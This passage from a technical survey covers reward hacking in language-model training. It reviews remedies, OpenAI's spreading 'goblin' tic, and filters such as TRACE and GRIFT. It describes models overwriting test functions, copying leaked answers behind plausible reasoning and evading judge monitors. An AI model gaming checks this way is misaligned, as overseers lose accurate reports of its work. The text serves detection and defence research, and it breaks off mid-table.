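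This cannot be a complete safeguard, because a student that matches its teacher's probabilities can still pick up the teacher's habits. The researchers also did not count such claims in the teacher's answers or repeat the SFT without them, so they had no control, like the one in Countdown-Code, to link the later cheating to particular examples. On-policy distillation left the students with more varied outputs than SFT did, which may have helped RL find real improvements instead of cheats.

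A second run weakens the simplest version of the explanation. This time the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer instead of telling it to maximise the score. After SFT and 896 steps of RL, the student had developed a new habit of writing outlines. When asked why solid-state drives need no defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and it received 30 points out of 30. A search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of its responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Changing the teacher's instructions had changed the exploit, but the judge still had the same weakness.

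SFT did not always lead to such poor results. In the main comparison on held-out science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.815 after SFT and RL, and 0.829 after on-policy distillation and RL. These scores came from a different judge that also gave no credit for bare claims.

### What each remedy needs and costs

Khalifa and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that cheated most. All four brought hacking below 20%, but they differ in what a developer has to know to use them and in how well the model solves the puzzles afterward.

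| Remedy | Information needed | Effect on honest performance |
|---|---|---|
| Remove exploits before SFT | An exact check of every example, once | True reward about 0.78, the highest of the four |
| Penalise exploits during RL | A tampering detector for every rollout | True reward recovers and keeps rising |
| Warn against cheating in the prompt | A description of the exploit | True reward about 0.40 with a mild warning, zero with a strict one |
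| Inoculation prompting | A description of the exploit | True reward drops early, then partly recovers |

Removing the exploits works best here, and the developer has to do it only once. In Countdown-Code, the check is a line of arithmetic. Most real tasks have no exact check, so developers have to use detectors that miss some exploits. The dose test suggests that such a partial clean-up may only slow the return of cheating in some models. Removing exploits from the data also leaves the loophole open, so it would not have helped with the two models that discovered cheating through RL alone.

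A penalty lowers the RL reward for exploits. A correct answer still earns 1 and a failure 0, but an exploit earns 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The detector can simply compare the files before and after, because every exploit in Countdown-Code changes something other than the blank for the answer. Larger penalties worked better. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, two cheat and two fail. With p = 0.25, an exploit earns 0.75 and the average is about 0.69, so GRPO still reinforces the exploit slightly. With p = 0.5, the exploit earns less than the average. If no rollout solves the puzzle, an exploit earns more than the failures even with p = 0.75, so these penalties are least effective on the hardest puzzles.

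The penalty's effect carried over to other tasks. As p increased, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on the LeetCode problems.

Warnings in the prompt are the easiest remedy to apply and stopped the cheating faster than penalties did, but they made the model much worse at solving puzzles. The strict warning prohibited changing the test or using any trick, and the model ended up solving no puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues do not explain why.

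In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, then removes it after training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*, using SFT data in which every solution to a Python problem hard-coded the answer to the visible test. In each training prompt, they told the model to write code that passes the given test and fails on other inputs. On ordinary prompts after training, the model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same data without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, presumably because the examples still taught it to write valid Python.

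Inoculation is meant to make the model associate cheating with the instruction rather than adopt it as its default. Consistent with this, instructions unrelated to cheating gave much less protection. Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions that make a model misbehave before training tend to work better in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. But one model benefited from inoculation even though none of the instructions had made it cheat beforehand, so the mechanism is not fully understood.

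The method is practical for filtered model outputs because developers don't need to know which examples are exploits. Adding the instruction to clean examples did not significantly reduce performance on the trained tasks. However, developers must know what kind of exploit to describe, so the method doesn't cover unanticipated exploits. Small changes in wording can also greatly alter its effect, and early experiments suggested that protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more willing to misbehave on request.

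Wichers and colleagues studied only SFT, whereas Khalifa and colleagues applied the method during RL. Their models cheated in nearly all outputs with the instruction and hardly at all once it was removed. The drawback is that a model that cheats throughout training gets little practice at honest solutions.

Models trained with the instruction can also remain misaligned in ways that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues found that after inoculated SFT, models behaved well on standard questions but became misaligned again when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt was harmless or meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but persisted when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning. Developers who inoculate a model therefore need to test it with prompts that resemble the training instruction.

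## How the word "goblin" spread through OpenAI's GPT-5 models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread by accident through the models behind ChatGPT. In otherwise ordinary answers, they began comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures for no good reason. OpenAI attributes the habit to a reward for a playful style, and says that reusing model outputs as supervised fine-tuning data then reinforced it. The evidence is much stronger for the role of the reward than for that of the reused data.

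### From a complaint to a reward signal

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

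With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became even more frequent, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose among personalities, each defined by a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor who enjoys the world's strangeness and undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly across personalities.

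A model told to be playful may well reach for goblins, so the prompt explained part of the pattern. But the word also seemed to become more common with each new model, which led OpenAI to suspect the training for personalities. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect outputs from RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compare them with outputs for the same task that did not. For each reward signal, such a comparison gives an uplift:

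uplift = (mean reward with the word) − (mean reward without it)

Comparing outputs within one task matters because a request for a fantasy story might both lead to mentions of goblins and tend to earn high scores, even if the word itself had no effect on the reward. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, with a positive uplift in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

This percentage is the share of datasets with a positive uplift, not the size of the uplift. A reward unrelated to the words would show a positive uplift in about half the datasets by chance. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If the datasets are independent, an unrelated reward would produce 16 or more positives out of 21 about 1.3% of the time. One signal might reach that level by luck if the researchers checked many. However,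 ChatGPT's traffic had already given reason to suspect this signal, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

It is less clear whether the reward favoured the words themselves. The most playful outputs may have scored highest and also contained the most goblins. Replacing the creatures with plain words and scoring the outputs again would have shown which was true, but OpenAI reports no such test. RL would make the word more common in either case. But if the reward favoured playfulness in general, RL could still promote some other tic after goblins were suppressed.

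### How RL carried the habit beyond the personality

OpenAI applied the personality reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions of "goblin" appeared in responses without the prompt. To find out whether the style was transferring to those responses, the researchers tracked how often creature words appeared with and without the prompt during training. Both rates rose together, by nearly the same proportion.

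This pattern would arise if RL changed something that both conditions share. For example, if training adds the same amount, δ, to the log-odds of a creature word with or without the prompt, it multiplies the rate of a rare word by about e^δ in both conditions. With δ = 1.4, the rate would rise from 1% to 3.9% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it, so people who had never chosen the personality would see the word about four times as often as before, though still rarely.

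This kind of transfer leaves a large gap between Nerdy responses and others. With a 78-fold difference at the start, only about 1% of other responses would mention a goblin by the time half of the Nerdy ones did. For the habit to become common everywhere, training would also have to raise its rate in ordinary responses in some other way.

A controlled experiment confirms that RL can spread a behaviour beyond the prompt used in training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems whose grader accepted a test function the model wrote itself. The system prompt during training always described an expert programmer. Afterwards, the model cheated in 49.8% of responses with that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to hack the reward. However, the programmer prompt is much blander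 than OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and every problem named the function that the grader would call, which may have made the cheating easier to transfer.

### Goblins in the fine-tuning data

OpenAI describes the second step as a feedback loop in which playful rollouts that contain the tic become supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, making the model more likely to produce the tic. It says that reusing outputs as preference data, which ranks responses against each other, can have a similar effect.

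When the researchers searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as related tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A test for correctness would not have removed these examples. OpenAI gives no count, so the contamination rate is unknown. It also does not say which model wrote the examples, or whether they still included the Nerdy prompt when they entered the dataset.

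Whether the training examples included the system prompt could matter a great deal. Zhao and colleagues built a dataset inspired by the OpenAI case. They gave a model the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, told it always to include the word "goblin", and collected its answers to general questions. They then fine-tuned models on these answers with no system prompt, with a specific one, or first without a prompt and then with a specific one. The table shows how often the resulting models mentioned goblins, averaged over three specific prompts.

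| SFT on goblin answers | Mentions with the specific prompt | Mentions with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When a model was trained only with a specific prompt, the habit stayed almost entirely within that prompt. When the model had first been trained without a system prompt, the same training raised goblin mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. If OpenAI's reused rollouts appeared in the SFT data without the Nerdy prompt, they could have taught the model to mention goblins as part of its ordinary style, and any later personality training could then have strengthened the habit everywhere. But Zhao and colleagues used only SFT in this test, and every training answer mentioned a goblin, so the result shows only that this mechanism is possible, not that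 it operated at OpenAI.

The 0.4% may be consistent with OpenAI's finding that mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate in both conditions. Models seldom mention goblins when answering general questions, so 0.4% could be a large relative increase.

### Why GPT-5.5 used the words more

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in the responses of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4. This would be expected if GPT-5.5 had learned the habit from SFT data, but other explanations are possible.

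One possible explanation for the increase in "goblin" is GPT-5.5's own RL. The model began training before OpenAI found the cause, and withdrawing the Nerdy personality from the product does not remove its reward from a training run. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 trained on that reward. If it did, transfer during RL could have produced at least some of the increase without reused outputs.

GPT-5.5 is less likely to have inherited the habit through its weights if The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, is accurate. A newly trained base model would not contain what GPT-5.4 had learned in RL, but it could have learned the habit from newer web text, including goblin-filled ChatGPT answers that people had posted online. OpenAI argued against an internet trend because the word clustered so strongly in the Nerdy personality. That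 argument does not apply to GPT-5.5, which never offered that personality.

Differences in what people ask ChatGPT could also affect how often a word appears, but they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Arena, a website where people compare models, saw it in its own traffic. The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena as confirming the trend across GPT models and noting that it had not instructed them to avoid gremlins.

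The same post shows how easily a quick test can miss such a habit. Its author asked five GPT-5 models short questions, ten times each. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 also didn't mention goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The author took the results as evidence that the habit did not come from RL, and leaned towards the idea that coding personas sometimes trigger it. But a one-word answer to the first question has no room for a metaphor, and zero mentions in ten responses is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

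To measure the effect of the reused data, OpenAI would have to train GPT-5.5 from the same base with and without the creature examples, keeping the RL the same. Repeating both runs without the Nerdy reward would show how much RL contributed and whether the two effects reinforce each other. Khalifa and colleagues made the first kind of comparison when they removed the exploits from their Countdown-Code data. The reused outputs are a plausible cause of GPT-5.5's increase, but OpenAI has published no such ablation, so the size of their contribution is unknown.

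### What OpenAI changed

Retiring the Nerdy personality had the quickest effect. If its users then saw the word "goblin" as rarely as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. But the model's weights stayed the same, so the habit remained in its other responses.

For future models, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured the creature words and filtered training data containing them. If OpenAI had only filtered the data, RL could have revived the habit, as it revived language mixing in DeepSeek-R1. Removing only the reward might not have been enough either, because SFT on the old rollouts could have taught the habit to a model that had never received the reward. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI understood the problem, so its behaviour is not a fair test of either change.

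OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The researcher Jakub Pachocki, for example, asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin (The Decoder, *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" and makes an exception when they are clearly relevant. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on his blog the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

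The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the model to mention creatures again. Instructions can also fail to override what a model has learned. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model until it accepted every harmful request in their test. When they then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse those requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them.

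Another approach, which OpenAI does not mention, is to keep a personality's habits from spreading while the model learns them. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the SFT loss:

L = L_task + D(π₀(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

Here L_task is the ordinary loss on the examples, π₀ is the model before training, π is the model being trained, and x is a question with no system prompt. The penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence D keeps the new model's responses to such questions close to the old model's. The researchers trained two models on goblin answers with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, this training spread the habit widely.

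| Model | Training prompt, without → with penalty | Other prompts, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0% → 61.0% | 39.4% → 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% → 64.0% | 50.5% → 6.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced goblin mentions under other prompts without reducing them under the training prompt. In the coding experiment, a similar penalty during RL cut cheating to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested, including the training prompt, and the model kept most of its accuracy gains. The researchers suggest that discouraging the exploit under one prompt gave RL fewer chances to find and reinforce it under another.

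The method depends on a clean reference model. If π₀ already mentions goblins without a system prompt, the penalty preserves that habit too. OpenAI would have needed to anchor the training to a model from before the habit spread, or to remove the habit first.

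## Filters for finding exploits among accepted outputs

After the acceptance test, a developer can search the surviving outputs for exploits and quirks. Suppose a filter catches a share r of the exploits and wrongly flags a share f of the other outputs. Removing the flagged outputs multiplies the odds of an exploit in the data by (1 − r)/(1 − f), according to the odds formula given earlier for acceptance tests. With r = 90% and f = 5%, the odds fall by a factor of 9.5. Developers seldom know r or f, because measuring them requires a set of correctly labelled outputs.

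Filters range from text rules that need almost no computing to methods that need minutes of computing per output. Running the fastest ones first saves money. *OffSeeker* (2026), which describes an agent for online research, applies five checks in sequence and discards an output at the first failure, so later checks have fewer outputs to process.

### Published filter lists

Several technical reports list their filters. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers the first reasoning examples for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) describes distillation from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that reasons about scientific images. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, is unusually detailed. Reflection generated part of Beam's SFT data with an earlier version of its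 model. The table omits the check for correct answers.

| Report | Outputs removed |
|---|---|
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Substantial repetition; clear guesswork; reasoning that disagrees with the summary; inappropriate language mixing or changes of style; suspected similarity to validation questions |
| *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* | Unsuitable length; calls to tools; missing reasoning or answer; repeated paragraphs, sentences or phrases |
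| *OffSeeker* | Empty or failed tool results; format errors; fewer than 8,192 or more than 131,072 tokens; poor overall quality, according to a language model |
| *S1-VL* | Repeated short phrases; repeated number sequences |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, tool use | Invalid tool calls; facts that the tools did not return; reasoning that disagrees with the action; pasted tool output; useless or repeated calls; shortcuts; reasoning in a different language from the user's |

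Most of these rules, like DeepSeek's for R1, target text that is broken or hard to read, and few concern exploits. Qwen3's rule against guesswork applies when a response clearly shows that the model guessed, so a guess followed by a plausible justification would pass.

Simple text statistics don't help with such cases. A rule based on length could not have separated the hacking and honest responses that Wang, Pham and colleagues compared during RL. On logic questions, hacking responses averaged 441 words and honest ones 431. On maths problems, the averages were 282 and 292.

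Repetition rules catch loops, in which a model keeps repeating the same passage. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) measures repetition by counting recurring sequences of four tokens, and finds that it rises with the length of the reasoning. Many of the most repetitive traces it inspected were loops. But some repetition is unavoidable in a long text, so a fixed threshold will also remove some long, legitimate solutions.

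Word lists are just as easy to run, but they find only the words someone thought to include. In OpenAI's case, a list of just "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed the raccoons and pigeons, and adding "frog" would have removed mostly legitimate uses.

A few simple rules target exploits. A model can try to satisfy a lenient judge by hedging or by giving several possible answers, so Beam's developers limited most maths and science answers to 200 characters. In web search, an answer that didn't match the reference exactly failed if it was longer than 150 characters and more than 4.5 times as long as the reference.

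They also dropped maths and science questions that a model could guess, including yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions, and questions whose reference answer, such as 0, 1 or π, was unusually common in the dataset. This keeps out many lucky guesses without judging individual responses, but it also removes honest solutions to those questions.

### Protecting and re-running the tests

When an exploit changes a file, a program can find it by comparing the files before and after, as the tampering detector in Countdown-Code did. The comparison takes almost no compute and makes few mistakes if the developer knows which files the model may edit. It misses exploits that leave the protected files alone, such as a program that returns stored answers.

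Developers can also grade the work in an environment the model can't access. For software tasks, the Beam team applied the model's changes in a separate environment and deleted later versions of the code that might reveal the solution. For some tasks, the verifier also rejected unauthorised changes to the settings that select which tests run. The team originally ran the agent and the verifier for terminal tasks in the same environment, but separated them because the shared setup was generally vulnerable to reward hacking.

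Testing a task for exploits before using it can protect every output later sampled from it. The Beam team gave an agent a list of known kinds of reward hack and told it to earn full marks on terminal tasks by submitting wrong or incomplete solutions. They removed every task where it succeeded. A model trained for weeks may still find a hack that this agent missed, and the team kept removing tasks when new hacks appeared during RL.

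Running accepted programs on held-out tests, which were not used to accept them, catches stored answers and many ordinary bugs. Extra tests can also reject correct programs, as the earlier figures for code tests showed. Most of the effort goes into writing good tests. A working program that the model copied from a leak will pass even perfect tests.

A developer can test for copying with a counterfactual prompt, which replaces the leaked answer with a wrong one, and asking the model again. If the model now fails, its earlier success probably depended on the leak. The test needs only one more response, but the developer has to know where the leak is, and could then remove it and sample again instead. The result also applies to the new response rather than the one in the dataset, and a model that solves a problem half the time may copy the answer in one attempt and work it out in the next. Counterfactual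 prompts are therefore most useful for measuring how well other filters work.

### Language models that read the reasoning

A language model judge can detect problems that no written rule covers. Beam's developers used one to check whether each SFT example followed its instructions and whether its reasoning matched its actions. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* used a similar judge to reject reasoning that took shortcuts. Judging takes more compute than applying a text rule because the judge has to read the whole output, but usually less than generating that output with a model of similar size.

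*Dockerless* (2026) shows that this kind of selection can improve the next model. It collected 16,000 runs of a coding agent without setting up an environment to run each repository's tests, used a model to rank them, and fine-tuned on the best 4,000. The resulting agent solved 60.6%, 47.7% and 35.3% of the problems on three software benchmarks, compared with 58.2%, 44.3% and 32.0% after training on 4,000 random runs. Training on all 16,000 did no better than the starting model. These results concern the general quality of the runs and don't show how many exploits the ranking removed. Keeping only the top quarter could even favour runs that the ranking model overrates.

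Judges find exploits most easily when the model mentions them in its reasoning. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) studied exploits that the model does not mention there. They trained models on maths and coding problems with two kinds of loophole. Some prompts contained the correct answer or a working solution. In other runs, the verifier was faulty, for example accepting any negative number as the answer to a maths problem.

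The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the detector flags). When a 3-billion-parameter model copied leaked maths answers, a 72-billion-parameter judge reached an F1 of about 0.7, mostly by detecting errors in the logic. On code, a 32-billion-parameter judge stayed below 0.1 because the model wrote a sensible explanation for the program it copied. The judge also did badly when models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer.

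Larger judges did better, though going from 14 to 72 billion parameters made little difference. Hacks by stronger models were harder to find because those models' reasoning was better written. Judges also did better when the model had to work out the leaked answer. For example, if the prompt gave 3×3+3 instead of 12, the model had to do the calculation in its chain of thought, where the judge could see it.

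The judges in these tests were Qwen2.5 models, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026. Stronger judges would probably find more, but even they cannot recover information that the text doesn't contain. Another difficulty is that most of the earliest exploits sampled in EleutherAI's experiment came from reasoning with no word such as "cheat" or "bypass".

During RL, Beam's developers gave their judge only the submitted code changes. They monitored the chain of thought separately and did not use it in the reward. They updated the judge's instructions as the model discovered new hacks. A list of known hacks written before training would have become outdated during the run.

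### Measuring how early the answer passes

Wang, Joshi and colleagues propose a method called TRACE that doesn't rely on what the reasoning says. They assume that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem. If so, a model that cheats can produce an acceptable answer long before it finishes its reasoning. TRACE tests this in four steps:

1. Cut the chain of thought off at several points, from its beginning to its end.
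2. At each point, force the model to answer immediately. For maths, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut.
3. Score the answers with the proxy reward and take the average.
4. Plot the average against the share of the reasoning kept, and compute the area under the curve.

The table shows two invented responses that both end with a passing answer.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
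|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Copied from a leak | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

TRACE counts a response as a hack if its area is larger than the average for the same model before RL. In the tests described above, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 on maths and about 0.6 on code. It also caught the models that added minus signs, because they gave negative answers even when interrupted early. When only part of the training data had a loophole, which is more realistic, TRACE still scored above 0.8 on maths.

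TRACE uses the same proxy reward that the model has learned to exploit, so the developer doesn't need to know what the loophole is. TRACE can also help find it. When the researchers divided responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, it correctly identified the leaked answers disguised as problem numbers. It did not identify them when the responses were grouped by a judge's verdicts instead.

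TRACE needs many extra answers for each response (25 in the example above), and for code each answer is a complete program. The method also fails when there is no reasoning to cut, as with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to skip it. It works poorly on guessable questions, since a model may settle on an option before it starts to reason. A model that overthinks easy problems also gets a high score on honest work.

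If the model before RL already uses some leaked answers, its average score rises, which raises the threshold and makes TRACE less sensitive. In a pipeline with several rounds, the checkpoint before the latest RL stage may have learned exploits from earlier SFT data, so it would be safer to take the threshold from a model that predates the first round.

### Grouping outputs by what they would teach

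Wang, Pham and colleagues developed GRIFT, short for Gradient Fingerprint, which looks inside the model. A gradient is the list of changes to a model's weights that would make a given text more likely. For an SFT example, it is the direction in which training on that example would push the model. GRIFT groups outputs whose gradients are similar, on the assumption that hacking and honest responses involve different computations:

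1. Find the five layers of the network that change its internal representation of the responses most, by comparing each layer's representation with the one before it.
2. Add a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to each of those layers.
3. For each response, compute the gradient of the ordinary SFT loss with respect to the adapters only.
4. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix to compress it to 1,024 numbers, and scale the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
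5. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each point with the nearest cluster centre.
6. Take the 16 responses closest to each centre and have an expert label them. The cluster with more honest responses becomes the clean one.
7. Score every response by its distance to the two centres:

hacking score = exp(−d_h) / (exp(−d_h) + exp(−d_c))

Here d_h and d_c are the squared distances from the response's fingerprint to the centres of the hacking and clean clusters. The score rises as the response gets closer to the hacking cluster.

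In the experiments, GPT-5.3 stood in for the expert. It labelled 32 responses per checkpoint, regardless of the total, without being told what the loophole was. GRIFT reached an F1 of about 80% on both logic questions and code, compared with about 60% for TRACE. A judge that read every response scored about 40% on logic and 10% on code, but it was a Qwen2.5 model, much weaker than the one that labelled GRIFT's clusters. The researchers say that having GPT-5 read every response would have cost substantially more.

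GPT-5.3's labels were good enough to tell the clusters apart, but they overestimated the clusters' purity. On code, it labeled as honest 94% to 100% of the responses it saw from the clean cluster, whereas counterfactual tests put the figure at 55% to 59%. A developer who relied on the labels would think the clean cluster contained almost no exploits, when more than 40% of it may have depended on the leak.

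GRIFT also needs a reasonable mixture of hacked and honest responses. On maths, its F1 was 0.77 after 5 steps of RL and 0.67 after 15. By step 20, 92% of the responses were hacks and F1 had fallen to 0.16. K-means tends to form clusters of similar size, so it splits a large group of hacks in two instead of isolating the few honest responses. It could likewise split the honest responses when exploits are rare. In a dataset with 1% exploits, the largest difference between gradients may have nothing to do with cheating. The experiments did not cover contamination that low.

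GRIFT takes an average of 2.82 minutes to compute a fingerprint for each response. Using adapters in every layer increases this to 10.2 minutes and gives worse results. At 2.82 minutes each, fingerprinting the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples in DeepSeek-R1's larger dataset would take about 28,000 hours. DeepSeek used around 5,000 GPU-hours to create its SFT datasets, although the hardware may not be comparable. GRIFT is therefore practical only for smaller datasets or for outputs that faster filters have already marked as suspicious.

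### Fine-tuning on the selected outputs

The most relevant test of GRIFT extends the leaked-answer experiment described earlier, in which the researchers fine-tuned a partly hacked RL checkpoint on a random sample of its own correct responses. They also fine-tuned the same checkpoint on subsets selected with TRACE and with GRIFT. As before, honest accuracy counts only problems the model still solves when the prompt contains a false hint.

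| Model | Maths, honest | Maths, with leak | Code, honest | Code, with leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL checkpoint at the start | 30.5% | 42.0% | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| SFT on random selection | 32.0% | 45.8% | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| SFT on TRACE selection | 35.0% | 47.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| SFT on GRIFT selection | 37.1% | 45.7% | 23.3% | 32.8% |
| More RL with the leak | 5.7% | 67.9% | 16.2% | 81.9% |
| RL without the leak | 48.4% | – | 36.5% | – |

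On maths, 88% of the responses GRIFT selected passed the counterfactual test, compared with 71% for TRACE. The cleaner data gave a slightly better model. GRIFT recovered a little over a third of the difference between the starting checkpoint and the model trained without the leak.

On code, fine-tuning on random or TRACE-selected responses left the model below its starting point. Selecting with TRACE also increased the model's reliance on the leak more than random selection did, which suggests that TRACE tended to select the wrong responses there. Only GRIFT improved honest accuracy and reduced accuracy with the leak.

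The researchers repeated the test on multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can pass by guessing. Accuracy started at 45.6% and rose to 48.3% with random selection, 50.4% with TRACE and 53.5% with GRIFT. Continuing RL instead lowered accuracy to 44.3%.

GRIFT beat TRACE on all three tasks, but the test sets were small. Its lead was about 9 of 440 maths problems and 7 of 230 logic questions, either of which could be chance. Its lead on code, about 21 of 271 problems, is less likely to be chance. A repeat with larger test sets would be more convincing.

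It is also unclear why GRIFT's models remained so far behind those trained without the leak. Some exploits were still in the data, and the starting checkpoint had already learned to use the leak. Fine-tuning only on responses that passed the counterfactual test would have helped separate these causes, but the researchers report no such run.

### Reconstructing what the model learned to pursue

Some exploits target a reward model instead of a test suite, for example by making answers needlessly long. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for these in *IR³* by comparing a model's responses before and after RL. They train a network to recognise the later responses. This gives them a reconstructed reward, which estimates what RL taught the model to pursue. They then split this reward into a sum of separate parts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into a few active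 features at a time.

To find the parts related to hacking, they compare a few hundred known hacks with ordinary responses. A feature is suspect if it raises the reward on the hacks and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. This divides the reward into R_clean and R_hack. For each prompt, they sample several responses and choose the one with the highest value of

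R_clean − η·R_hack

where η sets the strength of the penalty. They add it to the SFT data only if its R_hack is below a fixed limit.

R_hack was tested as a detector of excessive length, refusals of harmless requests, and a synthetic case of overoptimisation. Given one hacked and one clean response, R_hack was higher for the hacked one 86% to 91% of the time. The original reward correctly told the two apart 68% to 72% of the time. Fine-tuning on the selected responses cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 11.5%. Further RL with a penalty on R_hack cut them to 8.2%, but took about twice as much computation.

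Most of the work comes before any filtering. The autoencoder has to be trained, and its reconstruction kept improving with more data up to about 50,000 pairs of responses. Scoring an output afterwards takes little compute. However, the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled hacks, so somebody must already know what the exploit looks like. The experiments used an old 7-billion-parameter model and did not include coding.

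### Removing flagged outputs or penalising them

During RL, developers can either screen out flagged rollouts, so that they have no effect on training, or give them a lower reward.

Researchers compared these options by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on LeetCode problems. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and the model could replace that function with one it wrote. The share of responses that used this exploit to pass with a wrong solution rose from 0.09% before training to 79% after. The researchers tried several monitors to flag these responses and ran each version three times.

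With a monitor that was always right, the hacking rate stayed near 0% with penalties and reached 0.9% with screening. Both methods produced models that solved more problems than one trained without any loophole. Screening was slightly less effective because some correct solutions also unnecessarily replaced the test function. The monitor didn't flag these solutions, so RL continued to reinforce the replacement. An SFT filter that looks only for successful cheating would leave similar examples in the data.

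Penalties also worked better than screening when the monitor was inaccurate. Claude Haiku 4.5, as a judge, was right only about half the time during training, although it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. The model learned to cheat in two of the three runs that used this judge for screening, while the penalty still gave some protection. Across all the monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

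The penalty run that failed had a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. A correct solution earned 3 points plus 0.5 for its format, and the penalty was 3. A hack therefore earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it, the same as an honest failure, and 3.5 if the monitor missed it. Hacks earned an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, which was still more than an honest failure. In general, if the monitor catches a share r of the hacks and correctness earns c points, the penalty has to exceed c/r for hacks to earn less on average than honest failures. Here it needed to exceed 3.33.

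The same reasoning applies to Beam. Its developers gave flagged solutions the same reward as failed attempts of equal length. If their judge missed some hacks, then on problems the model couldn't solve, cheating would have earned more on average than failing.

Penalties did more damage than screening when the monitor flagged honest work. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems. But screening can fail badly if it removes too much. In one run, a monitor based on the model's internal activity eventually screened out more than half of the rollouts. The few hacks it missed then made up most of what the model learned from. Wrongly removing honest outputs from SFT data has the same effect.

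### How false positives remove hard tasks

Honest solutions to hard problems often look suspicious. They are longer, so they contain more repetition and give the model more opportunities to switch languages. They may also include failed attempts and guesses that the model later checks. A filter with a low overall false-positive rate can therefore still have a high rate on hard problems, which matter most.

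The example below applies a filter to the accepted outputs from the earlier table of easy and hard prompts. The filter catches 90% of the exploits on both kinds of prompt, but wrongly flags 2% of the honest solutions to easy prompts and 30% of the honest solutions to hard ones.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
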